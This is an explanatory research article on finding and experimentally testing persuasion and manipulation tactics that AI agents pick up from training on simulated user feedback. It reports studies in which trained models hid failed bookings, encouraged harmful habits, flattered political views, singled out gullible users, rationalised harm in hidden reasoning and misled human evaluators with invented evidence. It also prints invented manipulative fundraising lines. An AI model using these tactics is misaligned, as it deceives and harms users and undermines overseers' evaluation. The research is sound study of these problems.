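# Extracting Persuasion and Manipulation Tactics from Trained AI Policies and Testing Them on People

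## Why test a policy's tactics one at a time

Developers can train a conversational AI agent to draw a particular response from people, such as a good rating or a donation. The training strengthens whatever draws that response, which may include flattery, guilt or false promises that no developer wrote into the agent. Researchers then want to know which tactics the agent has picked up and whether any of them work on people. One method is to identify recurring tactics in the agent's conversations through content analysis, in which readers sort texts into categories by written rules. Researchers then test each tactic separately in an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive different messages.

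### How approval becomes a training signal

A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which an agent chooses what to say or do next. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent sends message $a$ when the conversation so far is $s$. A chatbot's policy is encoded in the billions of numerical settings of a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, and nobody can tell from those settings how the agent will treat a hesitant donor. Reinforcement learning changes the settings by trial and error. The agent tries out messages without being shown correct ones to copy, each message receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the settings so that messages with high rewards become more likely.

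Developers often use simulated users to supply the reward, because asking people to rate every attempt is expensive and exposes them to an agent that may be learning to mislead them. A simulated user is a model prompted to play a person with a given character and situation. It reacts to the agent's messages and produces a rating or a decision, which the training program turns into a number. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive.

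An invented example is a fundraising agent that chats with one person at a time and asks for a donation to a charity that supplies water filters. During training, a simulated user plays the potential donor, and the reward is 1 if the simulated user agrees to give and 0 otherwise. After training, the agent often does three things it rarely did before. It uses guilt ("You probably spent more than this on coffee last week"), mentions another donor's pledge to double any gift that arrives today, and gives facts about impact, such as what a filter costs and how many people drink from it. Agents roughly like this exist. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes training with a simulated user on two tasks, emotional support and persuading someone to give to charity. Its prompt for the persuader suggests logical, emotional or ethical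 appeals, depending on the listener.

A little algebra shows why guilt would spread through the invented agent's conversations. Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which it uses guilt, and let the simulated user agree at rate $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it does not. The average reward is

$$J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0,$$

and each increase in $p$ changes it in proportion to $r_1 - r_0$. Suppose the rates are 60% and 40%. An agent that uses guilt in one conversation out of ten earns 0.42 on average, and one that uses it in nine out of ten earns 0.58, so training pushes $p$ upward. Nothing in the expression records why the simulated user agreed. Good reasons and a bad conscience count the same, and the agent needs no wish to manipulate anyone for the tactic to take over.

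In the same expression, $r_1$ would equal $r_0$ if guilt never changed the simulated user's answer, so training would not favour guilt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that even when a system directly optimizes human feedback, its incentive to manipulate depends on its power to influence the people who give that feedback. A system that can easily change people will often have that incentive. Training that counts rewards over a longer stretch of conversation adds opportunities to manipulate, because an early message can then be rewarded for a later yes.

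But $r_1$ and $r_0$ describe only the simulated user. If people give 20% of the time whether or not the agent makes them feel guilty, the climb from 0.42 to 0.58 in the simulation would not bring the charity any more donations. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) explains that simulated users have quirks, such as a readiness to agree with a model's errors, and that training can teach a policy to exploit these quirks instead of doing the task well. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) provides some evidence for this concern, as it found clear shifts in simulated participants but barely any in people.

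Fluent, human-sounding replies are weak evidence that a simulator responds to tactics as people do. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* checked its simulator by having three annotators read 50 pairs of conversations, one of each pair with a human and the other with the simulator. Their labels split 48% "human", 32% "simulator" and 20% "cannot identify". This tests whether the text could pass for a person's, but a simulator could pass easily and still give in to guilt far more or far less often than people do. Giving in too rarely is harder to notice, because training would never teach the agent a tactic that simulated users ignore. The tactic would then be missing from the agent's transcripts, though it might work very well on people.

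### Persuasion, manipulation and tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion forcibly restricts the person's choices.

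Manipulation is defined by its process, so a failed attempt is still manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is present whenever someone tries to subvert another person's deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt changes a belief or an action, and on whether the change is bad for the person. Philosophers have also defined manipulation as an attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes Robert Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and Gregory Whitfield's 2020 definition, which refers to an "intentional attempt".

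A trial measures how far a tactic moves people. Judging whether the tactic is manipulative requires a separate look at how it works. An agent that uses guilt may still be manipulative even if guilt has no effect on giving, and a large effect would not make facts about impact manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate and manipulative influence may both contribute to it.

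Whether a tactic is manipulative is often contestable, as it is with guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into those that see it as bypassing reason, those that see it as trickery and those that see it as pressure. One influential version of the first kind requires the influence to be hidden, which fits guilt trips badly because people usually notice them. Trickery accounts fit better, since a guilt trip tricks its target into feeling inappropriate or excessive guilt. The judgement then depends on how much guilt would have been appropriate. A reader who thinks it seriously wrong to refuse the price of a water filter may see no manipulation in the line about coffee. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a still narrower definition, on which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user toward an objective hidden from that user.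 This would seem to exclude an agent that openly asks for a donation, however much guilt it uses.

The other two tactics can be honest or misleading. The matching pledge is honest, relevant information if the second donor exists and will give only when others do. If there is no such donor, it is a lie. If the donor exists but would have given the full sum anyway, the pledge is misleading, and nobody could detect this from the transcript. An agent can also mislead with true facts about impact by choosing which ones to mention, even though presenting such facts looks like the clearest case of rational persuasion.

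Intent adds a further difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. What would count as deliberate in a policy produced by the arithmetic above is unclear, and transcripts alone will not settle the question. The workable definition for sorting messages therefore leaves intent out and defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's reasoning.

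Researchers can learn a lot from an experiment without agreeing on what counts as manipulation. For example, two people who disagree about whether using guilt is manipulative can still accept the same estimate of how it affects donations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the specific feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. That feature is close to a tactic, which is a recurring way of influencing someone, described well enough for a second reader to recognise it in a conversation about something else. It has to recur because a single odd sentence in one conversation is little evidence about the policy. Researchers also use the terms "strategies", "techniques" and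 "cues", usually for the same thing.

### Two tests that answer different questions

The obvious way to find out whether the fundraising agent works on people is whole-policy replay, in which researchers have the trained agent, unchanged, talk to participants and compare them with people who did not talk to it. Akbulut and colleagues ran the closest large-scale study to this, though they steered Google's Gemini 3 Pro with prompts rather than training it for the purpose. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked with the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, or read static information cards. The conversations often changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, though much less reliably on health than on finance.

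They also compared two prompts, one that told the model to use specific manipulative tactics and one that gave it only the goal. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one such tactic under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. The tactics may have had no effect, some may have helped while others backfired, or the first prompt may have led the model to leave out better arguments. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants saw the tactics in whatever mixture the model produced.

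As a made-up example, suppose that 20% of people donate after a plain request and 32% after a conversation with the fundraising agent. Replay would show that the agent raises giving by 12 percentage points, but not how much each tactic contributes. If the tactics' effects simply add up, which they may not, guilt could account for all 12 points. Guilt could equally lower giving by 4 points while the matching pledge raises it by 10 and the facts raise it by 6. In the first case, a charity that removed the guilt would lose everything the agent gained. In the second, removing it would raise more money and treat donors better.

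Researchers use isolated treatments to find out which part of an agent's behaviour moves people, since replay only tests whether the agent as a whole does. An isolated treatment differs from its comparison condition in one tactic, as nearly as researchers can manage. For example, the two conditions might use the same donation request with and without an appeal to guilt. Researchers assign people to the versions at random, so apart from chance differences the two groups differ only in what they read, and the difference in their giving estimates the tactic's effect.

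Testing one tactic at a time can also produce results that stay useful after the agent is replaced. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a replay result may describe a system that is gone within months. An estimate of the effect of appeals to guilt, made with messages that anyone can read and reuse, is relevant to any agent that makes similar appeals, and it gives developers a specific behavior to train out. This approach also has an ethical advantage, because a review board can read every message before participants do, which it cannot do when an agent improvises.

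The more a tactic's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, the less well the estimate carries over. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), which tested tactics for charity appeals on simulated users, lists as a limitation that it evaluated each tactic alone and within a single turn, whereas real persuaders often combine and sequence them. For example, an agent might wait until someone mentions their children before it brings up guilt, and a fixed message does not reproduce that. Replay is the better test for deciding whether to release a particular agent, because it includes the timing and tailoring. Testing tactics separately is better for explaining the result and for drawing conclusions about the next agent.

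Researchers collect transcripts from the agent, name the tactics that recur in them, and label the transcripts with those tactics. They then write messages that differ in one tactic, randomly assign them to people, and compare the measured effects with the effect of the whole policy. No published study appears to have done all of this with an agent trained on simulated users, so the evidence for the method comes from studies that each carry out part of it.

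## Collecting transcripts that show what training changed

A trained agent's transcripts contain plenty of persuasion that the training did not produce. Language models learn from human writing, including sales letters and charity appeals, so the invented fundraising agent may have thanked people warmly for their time before it earned its first reward. To find out which tactics training added, researchers also need transcripts from the agent before training, collected under the same conditions.

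### The same openings before and after

Researchers begin with a set of opening situations, each of which fixes who the simulated user is and what that user writes first. They run every opening through the agent saved before training and through the agent saved after it, with the same instructions and the same simulated user. An agent picks its words partly at random, so each opening needs several runs. For a tactic $k$ and a type of user $u$, the change to look for is

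$$\Delta_k(u) = q_k^{\text{after}}(u) - q_k^{\text{before}}(u),$$

where $q$ is the share of conversations that contain the tactic. Suppose the fundraising agent used guilt in 5% of conversations before training and 60% after, and thanked people in 80% before and 82% after. Thanks would be the more common of the two in the final transcripts, but only guilt looks like a product of training.

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If researchers run the openings through several checkpoints, they can see when a tactic appeared and whether it spread as the reward rose. That doesn't prove that the reward caused the change, because further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A second agent, trained by the same method on a different reward, is a better control.

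Conversations with the original and trained agents also diverge after the first reply. If the trained agent irritates people, they will refuse it more often, giving it more occasions to use guilt even if it responds to each refusal exactly as it did before training. To separate changes in how the agent responds from changes in the situations it meets, researchers can give both versions the same first few turns and compare only the next message.

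### What one agent learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers had found that simulated users were very bad at giving occasional thumbs directly, so they derived the thumbs from these ratings. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. KTO then adjusted the model for the next round.

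Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings across four settings, enough that the agent never got the same one twice. What the agent learned therefore had to work on users it had not seen before.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice, and to leave out the consequences |
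| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | To hide the failure |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user going ahead, because the simulation makes the experience a good one | To play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political-questions | Asks about a contested subject and has a clear political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

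Before training, the agent behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of the action-advice conversations. In the political setting, it already flattered users' opinions a good deal, and training increased this. Someone who read only the final transcripts would therefore attribute too much of the flattery to training.

Williams and colleagues trained until the reward levelled off and examined the checkpoint with the highest reward, since a developer would probably choose that one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations for qualities such as harm and deception. For action-advice, the researchers instead counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action, which doesn't show which tactic led the user to take it.

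These experiments are now old, and they don't show how much manipulation a current agent would learn from the same sort of training. The agent had only one or two turns in each conversation, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but those models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

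#### Three ways to hide a failed booking

The booking setting is the most instructive for naming tactics. Sometimes the agent lied that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the booking, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Sometimes it carried on as if no error had occurred, perhaps by requesting more details.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini separate scoring instructions for each of these behaviors, which a single label for deception would have merged. The instructions included rules to keep the behaviors apart. A conversation in which the assistant admitted the failure got the lowest score for both discouraging and carrying on, and a false claim of success did not count as carrying on.

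Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before the agent trained on them. The separate labels showed that, in the booking setting, the agent no longer learned to lie but learned to discourage users from booking instead, so counting only lies would have made the filter look successful.

The set-up made it easy for the agent to discover that it could conceal errors. The agent was told that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and the simulated user was instructed to dislike errors. The agent mostly behaved well with the same instructions before training, so training did change its behavior. But showing that agents discover the three tactics unaided would require repeating the comparison without those hints.

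### Tactics reserved for a few users

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues call such users gameable, and in therapy-talk they then mixed them with users who rewarded sound advice. The agent could see background notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

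If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 transcripts would include about two of them, and a reader could easily dismiss two bad conversations as flukes. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the agent trained with this mix of users scored about the same as the original model.

Researchers can address this by sampling enough conversations with each type of user to compare them, and by including pairs of openings that differ in a single trait. When Williams and colleagues wrote such pairs, the agent gave harmful encouragement to the gameable user and appropriate advice to the other. These pairs work only if researchers know which trait to vary, and the trait can be arbitrary. In one follow-up, the only difference in the users' notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked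 blue. The agent learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible.

Other follow-ups removed the background notes. When the two types of user had identical openings, the agent could tell them apart only by what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. A sample of first replies would miss much of this, so the conversations have to run for at least as long as they did in training. The openings should also come from the same pool as the training openings, or the cue that triggers the tactic may never appear. Usually only developers have that pool, which seriously limits what outside researchers can find.

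The more recent *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also finds that training on simulated people can increase deception. Its models learned from simulated audiences in three tasks, one of them sales, and small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. Training to sell to simulated customers also made the models better at writing product descriptions that led real people to buy. This is an encouraging sign that simulated users can be realistic, and it contrasts with the weak effects on people that Doudkin and colleagues found. But the result concerns whole product descriptions, and broad categories such as "harmful rhetoric" would have to be narrowed to specific tactics before researchers could add them to one message and leave them out of another.

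### Finding candidate tactics

#### Close reading

The simplest way to find candidate tactics is to read two sets of transcripts side by side. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgements. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a separate model trained on people's ratings or preferences. Another model wrote computer programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

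Wen and colleagues then had people judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 sampled questions for each task. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes per answer, and ten students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while correctness barely improved. People also became easier to fool. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted changed as follows:

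| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues read the models' outputs alongside the evaluators' comments to find out how the models misled people. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation, argued more consistently, and made subtler errors about cause and effect. The trained programming model wrote code that seemed harder to read but passed every test the evaluators tried. The researchers then measured the code's readability and found that the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named units that make code easier to follow) and a more complex structure.

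The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was less convincing and some of it was nonsense. A count of invented evidence might have barely changed after training. Close reading can catch a tactic that training improved but didn't make more common, which a comparison of before-and-after rates can miss.

Wen and colleagues also included the kind of control described above. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness instead of using a reward that imitated human judgement, its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

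However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously disputes the training setup and attributes much of the result to major bugs. (Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.) The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut them to 482 during training, usually too little to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward didn't see the story at all. When they repeated the original training, the agent chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

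They then fixed one of the three set-ups by supplying the full story, using a newer model and giving it room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly along with the reward, though they did not repeat the human evaluation. When they removed the missing text again in the new set-up, accuracy fell, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so missing text alone may not explain that pattern. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check it.

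An agent that has never seen the relevant passage can offer little except invented quotations to support its answer. The habits Wen and colleagues described did appear in their models' outputs, but it is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would produce them. Researchers who collect transcripts should record exactly what the agent and the source of its reward could see, or they may mistake quotations invented because a page was missing for a learned tactic.

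#### Clustering

Reading every transcript is impractical when there are tens of thousands, but clustering programs can sort the messages into groups. They turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and group messages whose lists are close. Researchers can then look for groups that grew after training and read a sample from each. However, the groups tend to follow subject matter rather than tactic. Messages that encourage gambling may be grouped with messages that warn against it, and two messages that both use guilt may be separated because one is about coffee and the other is about holidays.

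#### Differences proposed by a language model

A language model can instead read both sets of texts and propose how they differ. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) introduces a procedure for this that guards against plausible but false proposals. The procedure was designed for randomised trials with text outcomes, but it also suits transcripts from two versions of an agent.

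Researchers first split the texts at random into two parts. The language model reads the first part, with each text marked by group, and proposes themes and a scale for each, such as a 0 to 3 rating of how strongly a message appeals to guilt. Researchers can drop or reword themes at this stage as long as they have not looked at the second part. A person then scores the texts in the second, held-out part without knowing which group they came from, and the difference in average scores between the groups tests each theme. A pattern that arose by luck in the first part is unlikely to turn up in the second. With paired transcripts, both versions of an opening should go into the same part so that the situations in the held-out texts are new.

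A human also scores the transcripts because a language model may misapply its own labels. Modarressi and colleagues give the example of a model that counts texts about boats as texts about cars. The groups might well differ, but not in the labeled trait. If a model counted every mention of a needy child as a guilt appeal, researchers could test guilt appeals on people when training had taught the agent to tell stories.

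Before anyone looks for themes, the same split can show whether the two sets differ at all. A language model guesses which group each held-out text belongs to, and researchers compare its success with what it would achieve if they shuffled the true labels. If $m$ of $B$ shuffles give a result at least as good as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+B}.$$

Modarressi and colleagues tried this on 200 econometrics abstracts, which one team member had sorted into two groups by whether they matched their own research interests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 86% of the held-out half correctly, compared with 71% for always choosing the larger group. None of 10,000 shuffles did as well, so $p$ was about 0.0001. The model proposed five themes, including an emphasis on cause and effect, and another team member's scores showed clear differences between the groups. Supervised topic models, an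 older method that looks for sets of words that predict the group, were unreliable with so few texts.

They also measured how much of the difference the themes capture. In terms of accuracy $A$,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_{\text{themes}} - A_{\text{trivial}}}{A_{\text{full text}} - A_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

If the theme scores alone had allowed 83% correct guesses (an invented figure), completeness would be $(83-71)/(86-71) = 0.8$. A low value for an agent's transcripts would suggest that training had changed something the list leaves out. A high value doesn't rule this out, because a tactic that the agent uses on 2% of people hardly helps anyone guess which version wrote a typical transcript. Researchers therefore need to run the comparison within each type of user as well.

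Some of the differences will have nothing to do with persuasion, such as a new greeting. The rest are candidate tactics, which need definitions and rules before other people can identify them consistently.

### Why the agent's stated reasoning is weak evidence

The reasoning a language model writes before it answers may not reveal its tactics. Williams and colleagues looked for tactics in the reasoning of a therapy-talk agent trained on a population with 10% gameable users. They gave the agent a hidden scratchpad and told it to keep questioning why it had chosen its goals. Its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

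In an extreme test, the opening stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this particular user. The agent advised against the drug in only one of 20 responses. In another, it reversed the claim in its reasoning, writing that the doctors were certain he would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the agent was justifying conduct that training had rewarded, even though the training had involved no written reasoning.

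A few scratchpads did mention exploiting the user or keeping control over him, but these statements are no more trustworthy than the kind-sounding justifications. Williams and colleagues used very forceful instructions because gentler ones produced only vague remarks, and they cite earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. They draw no firm conclusion about intent.

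Researchers can learn more by changing something about the user and seeing whether the advice changes. Williams and colleagues gave the agent two versions of a man tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, identical except for his character traits. The agent urged the dependent version to take the drug and helped the more reflective one look for alternatives. That is good evidence that the traits affected the advice, whatever the scratchpad contained. Researchers can still use scratchpads to get ideas for which traits to vary.

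Asking for reasoning can also change the tactic. Without a scratchpad, the booking agent typically pretended that the tool had worked and made up details. With a scratchpad, it made up nothing but still did not mention the error. Transcripts used to find tactics should therefore come from the agent as it was trained, and transcripts with added reasoning should be kept in a separate set.

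## Building the list of tactics

Candidate tactics such as "makes people feel bad about refusing" or "hides the error" are too vague for two readers to apply in the same way. Researchers therefore write a codebook, which gives each tactic a definition, some examples and rules for doubtful cases. Coders, who may be people or language models, then use it to label the transcripts. Mistakes in the codebook carry over into later experiments. For example, if it merges guilt with pity, an experiment that uses its categories cannot measure people's responses to the two separately.

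### What makes a category usable

A tactic's definition should describe what the agent wrote, because coders can't see what the reader felt. For example, "makes the donor feel guilty" is a poor definition. Coders can use "presents the donor's own spending or comfort as a reason to give" instead, because they can underline the words that meet it.

The most observable way to define a tactic is with a list of words. Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, used fifteen tactics to describe how people haggle over products, and detected some of them by searching for set expressions. For instance, they counted "please" as a sign of polite communication. Such a search gives the same result every time, but it would also label "please stop wasting my time" as polite. Perfect agreement between coders therefore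 doesn't show that their labels are correct.

Definitions based on psychology make coders guess why a line works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) organises AI persuasion by mechanisms, the mental processes that explain why an influence works, and by the model features that use them. It presents these mechanisms as a starting point for reducing harm, not as a complete list. In a request for a donation, a line about someone's coffee spending might work through guilt, through embarrassment or by making the donation look small, and the coder can't tell which. It is safer to record what the line does with words and leave the mechanism open.

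The same goes for the label "manipulative". El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in theory but concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. If a codebook has one label for health facts and another for shaming, coders can record both without deciding whether the coach was manipulative.

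Researchers also have to choose the unit of text that receives a label, which may be a sentence, a message or a whole conversation. Small units show how often tactics occur and in what order, but they miss tactics that span several messages, such as asking for 50 dollars and then, after a refusal, asking for 5. A coder who labels whole conversations can catch that sequence, but a tactic used once then counts the same as one used ten times.

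Often a piece of text matches two definitions. "For the price of your coffee, a child could drink clean water for a month" contains a fact about impact and an implied criticism of the reader's spending. Researchers can allow both labels, as Zhou and colleagues did by giving each of their fifteen tactics a separate yes or no for every message. Or they can allow only one label and write a rule for choosing between the tactics. Single labels are simpler to analyse, but they undercount any tactic that the agent habitually combines with a more noticeable one. With multiple labels, researchers can also see that the agent delivers guilt and facts together, and that they must separate the two before testing either on people.

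A codebook also needs categories for text that matches none of the listed tactics. Two work best, one for text with no persuasive purpose, such as a greeting, and one for attempts at influence that the list didn't foresee. If coders put both kinds in the same category, a new tactic can become more common without anyone noticing.

### The PersuasionForGood scheme

Many studies of persuasive chatbots use categories of tactics from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations of about ten turns each, and 54% of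 the persuaders' partners donated.

Wang and colleagues drafted their categories from theories of persuasion and a first look at ten randomly chosen conversations. About half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings, so they coded each sentence separately. Four research assistants independently coded ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme, then did two rounds of practice on five more. By the end, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 for every category, where 1 means perfect agreement between coders and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assistants then divided up the remaining conversations, bringing the total coded to 300.

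The scheme has seven appeals, which are meant to change the person's mind, and three inquiries, which are questions the persuader asks to build a relationship and make later appeals more personal.

| Tactic | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence, for example that a donation will help children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a story or tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt | 237 |
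| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials or achievements | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one | 134 |
| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to donate, as an example to follow | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate, how much is possible and so on | 362 |
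| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the person knows the charity | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the person's opinions or expectations about the task | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the person's own experience of charity | 151 |
| No tactic | Greets, thanks, comments, asks for a donation | 1,737 |

The agreement figure is weaker evidence of consistent labelling than it seems. The labelled conversations contain about 14 persuader sentences each, so five typical ones would contain about 72 sentences. Only one or two of those would be personal stories, too few for that category's alpha to mean much. Each assistant then worked alone, so nobody knows whether the four kept labelling consistently over the rest of the 300 conversations.

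The definitions also rest on different kinds of feature. Personal stories are defined by their form, donation information by its subject, and emotion appeals by the feeling they are meant to produce, so one sentence can easily be all three. Wang and colleagues recognised this, but they kept only the most salient tactic for each sentence to simplify the program they trained to recognise tactics. The program sometimes misclassified personal stories as emotion appeals, and foot-in-the-door as logical appeals. The second error is understandable, because a sentence like "Even five cents can help save children's life" makes the request look small and also gives a reason to agree.

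Another problem is that the sentence contains no second, larger request. Neither do the two example sentences that Wang and colleagues give for foot-in-the-door, one of which is about feeding a child on a dollar a day. In a sample conversation, the sentence labelled foot-in-the-door says that small amounts mean a lot in poor countries, and it comes after the persuader has already suggested giving the full 30 cents. Because they labelled individual sentences, coders seem to have marked something closer to "small gifts help". That may be an effective tactic too, but an experimenter who wrote a small request followed by a large one would be testing a different tactic.

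For the hypothetical fundraising agent, the emotion category would be the most troublesome. It covers guilt, empathy, anger and storytelling, so if emotional appeals increased after training, researchers could not tell whether the agent had learned to make people feel guilty or to describe thirsty children. They would have to split the category to isolate guilt.

Wang and colleagues gave persuaders tips on different tactics, with example sentences, before the conversation, so the tactic counts don't show how people persuade without such tips. Credibility appeals may be common because the charity is easy to look up, or because the tips made them seem like a good idea.

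### What a list from human fundraising leaves out

The row for "no tactic" contains 40% of the sentences, including every request for a donation. Every conversation has to contain a request, whether or not the person gives, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that requests could not influence the outcome and left them off the list. They also worried that such a frequent category would dilute their results.

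The first reason is sound if the aim is to explain why some conversations succeed and all that matters is whether a request occurs. It is much weaker if the aim is to describe how training changed an agent. For example, one agent may accept a refusal after asking once, while another may ask six times. Researchers could count these requests with the full scheme, which has labels for proposing an amount and for asking someone to give more. With only the ten tactics, they would label all six requests "no tactic" and miss the agent's persistence.

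Williams and colleagues trained a booking agent that hid failed bookings by lying, discouraging the user or carrying on regardless. This agent is a harder test of the list. The PersuasionForGood scheme would not label the lie "Your flight is booked" as a tactic. "Do you really want to visit New York in this weather?" could pass for a task-related inquiry because it asks for the user's opinion, and so could a request for further details after a booking had failed. Someone comparing labels from before and after training might therefore mistake the manipulation for greater interest in users.

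The scheme cannot identify lies in fundraising either, because an invented charity rating and a genuine one both count as credibility appeals. Adding "lying" as an eleventh tactic would not help much if coders had to choose between it and "credibility appeal". Almost any tactic can be honest or dishonest, so a codebook can have a separate column for truth. Coders would then record an invented rating as both a credibility appeal and false.

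Coders then need records beyond the transcript, such as the booking tool's output, because "Your flight is booked" reads the same whether the booking succeeded or failed. For the matching pledge, they need facts about the second donor. If such records are missing, "cannot tell" is a better label than a guess.

A list of tactics taken from human fundraising has no category for a booking agent that lies, which is a reason not to use the list unchanged. It may still be a useful starting point, depending on what researchers add.

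### Starting from theory or from transcripts

#### Lists from theory

*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* draws on the literature on influence to expand Wang and colleagues' ten tactics to 31, in seven groups. Several additions come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including reciprocity, scarcity and door-in-the-face, in which the persuader makes a large request and then a smaller one. Others, such as time pressure and framing, come from research on decision-making. Language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, helped draw up the list.

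A theory-based list can include tactics that no one has yet seen the agent use, which helps when an agent uses a tactic on only a few users. It also makes results easier to compare across studies. But a long list can contain tactics that never come up. The paper gave its tactics to an agent built on GPT-4o and had it write one reply in each of 1,000 varied situations. The agent used one of the new tactics in 327 replies and never used four of them, including door-in-the-face. That tactic needs two requests, so it had little chance to appear in a test with one reply per situation.

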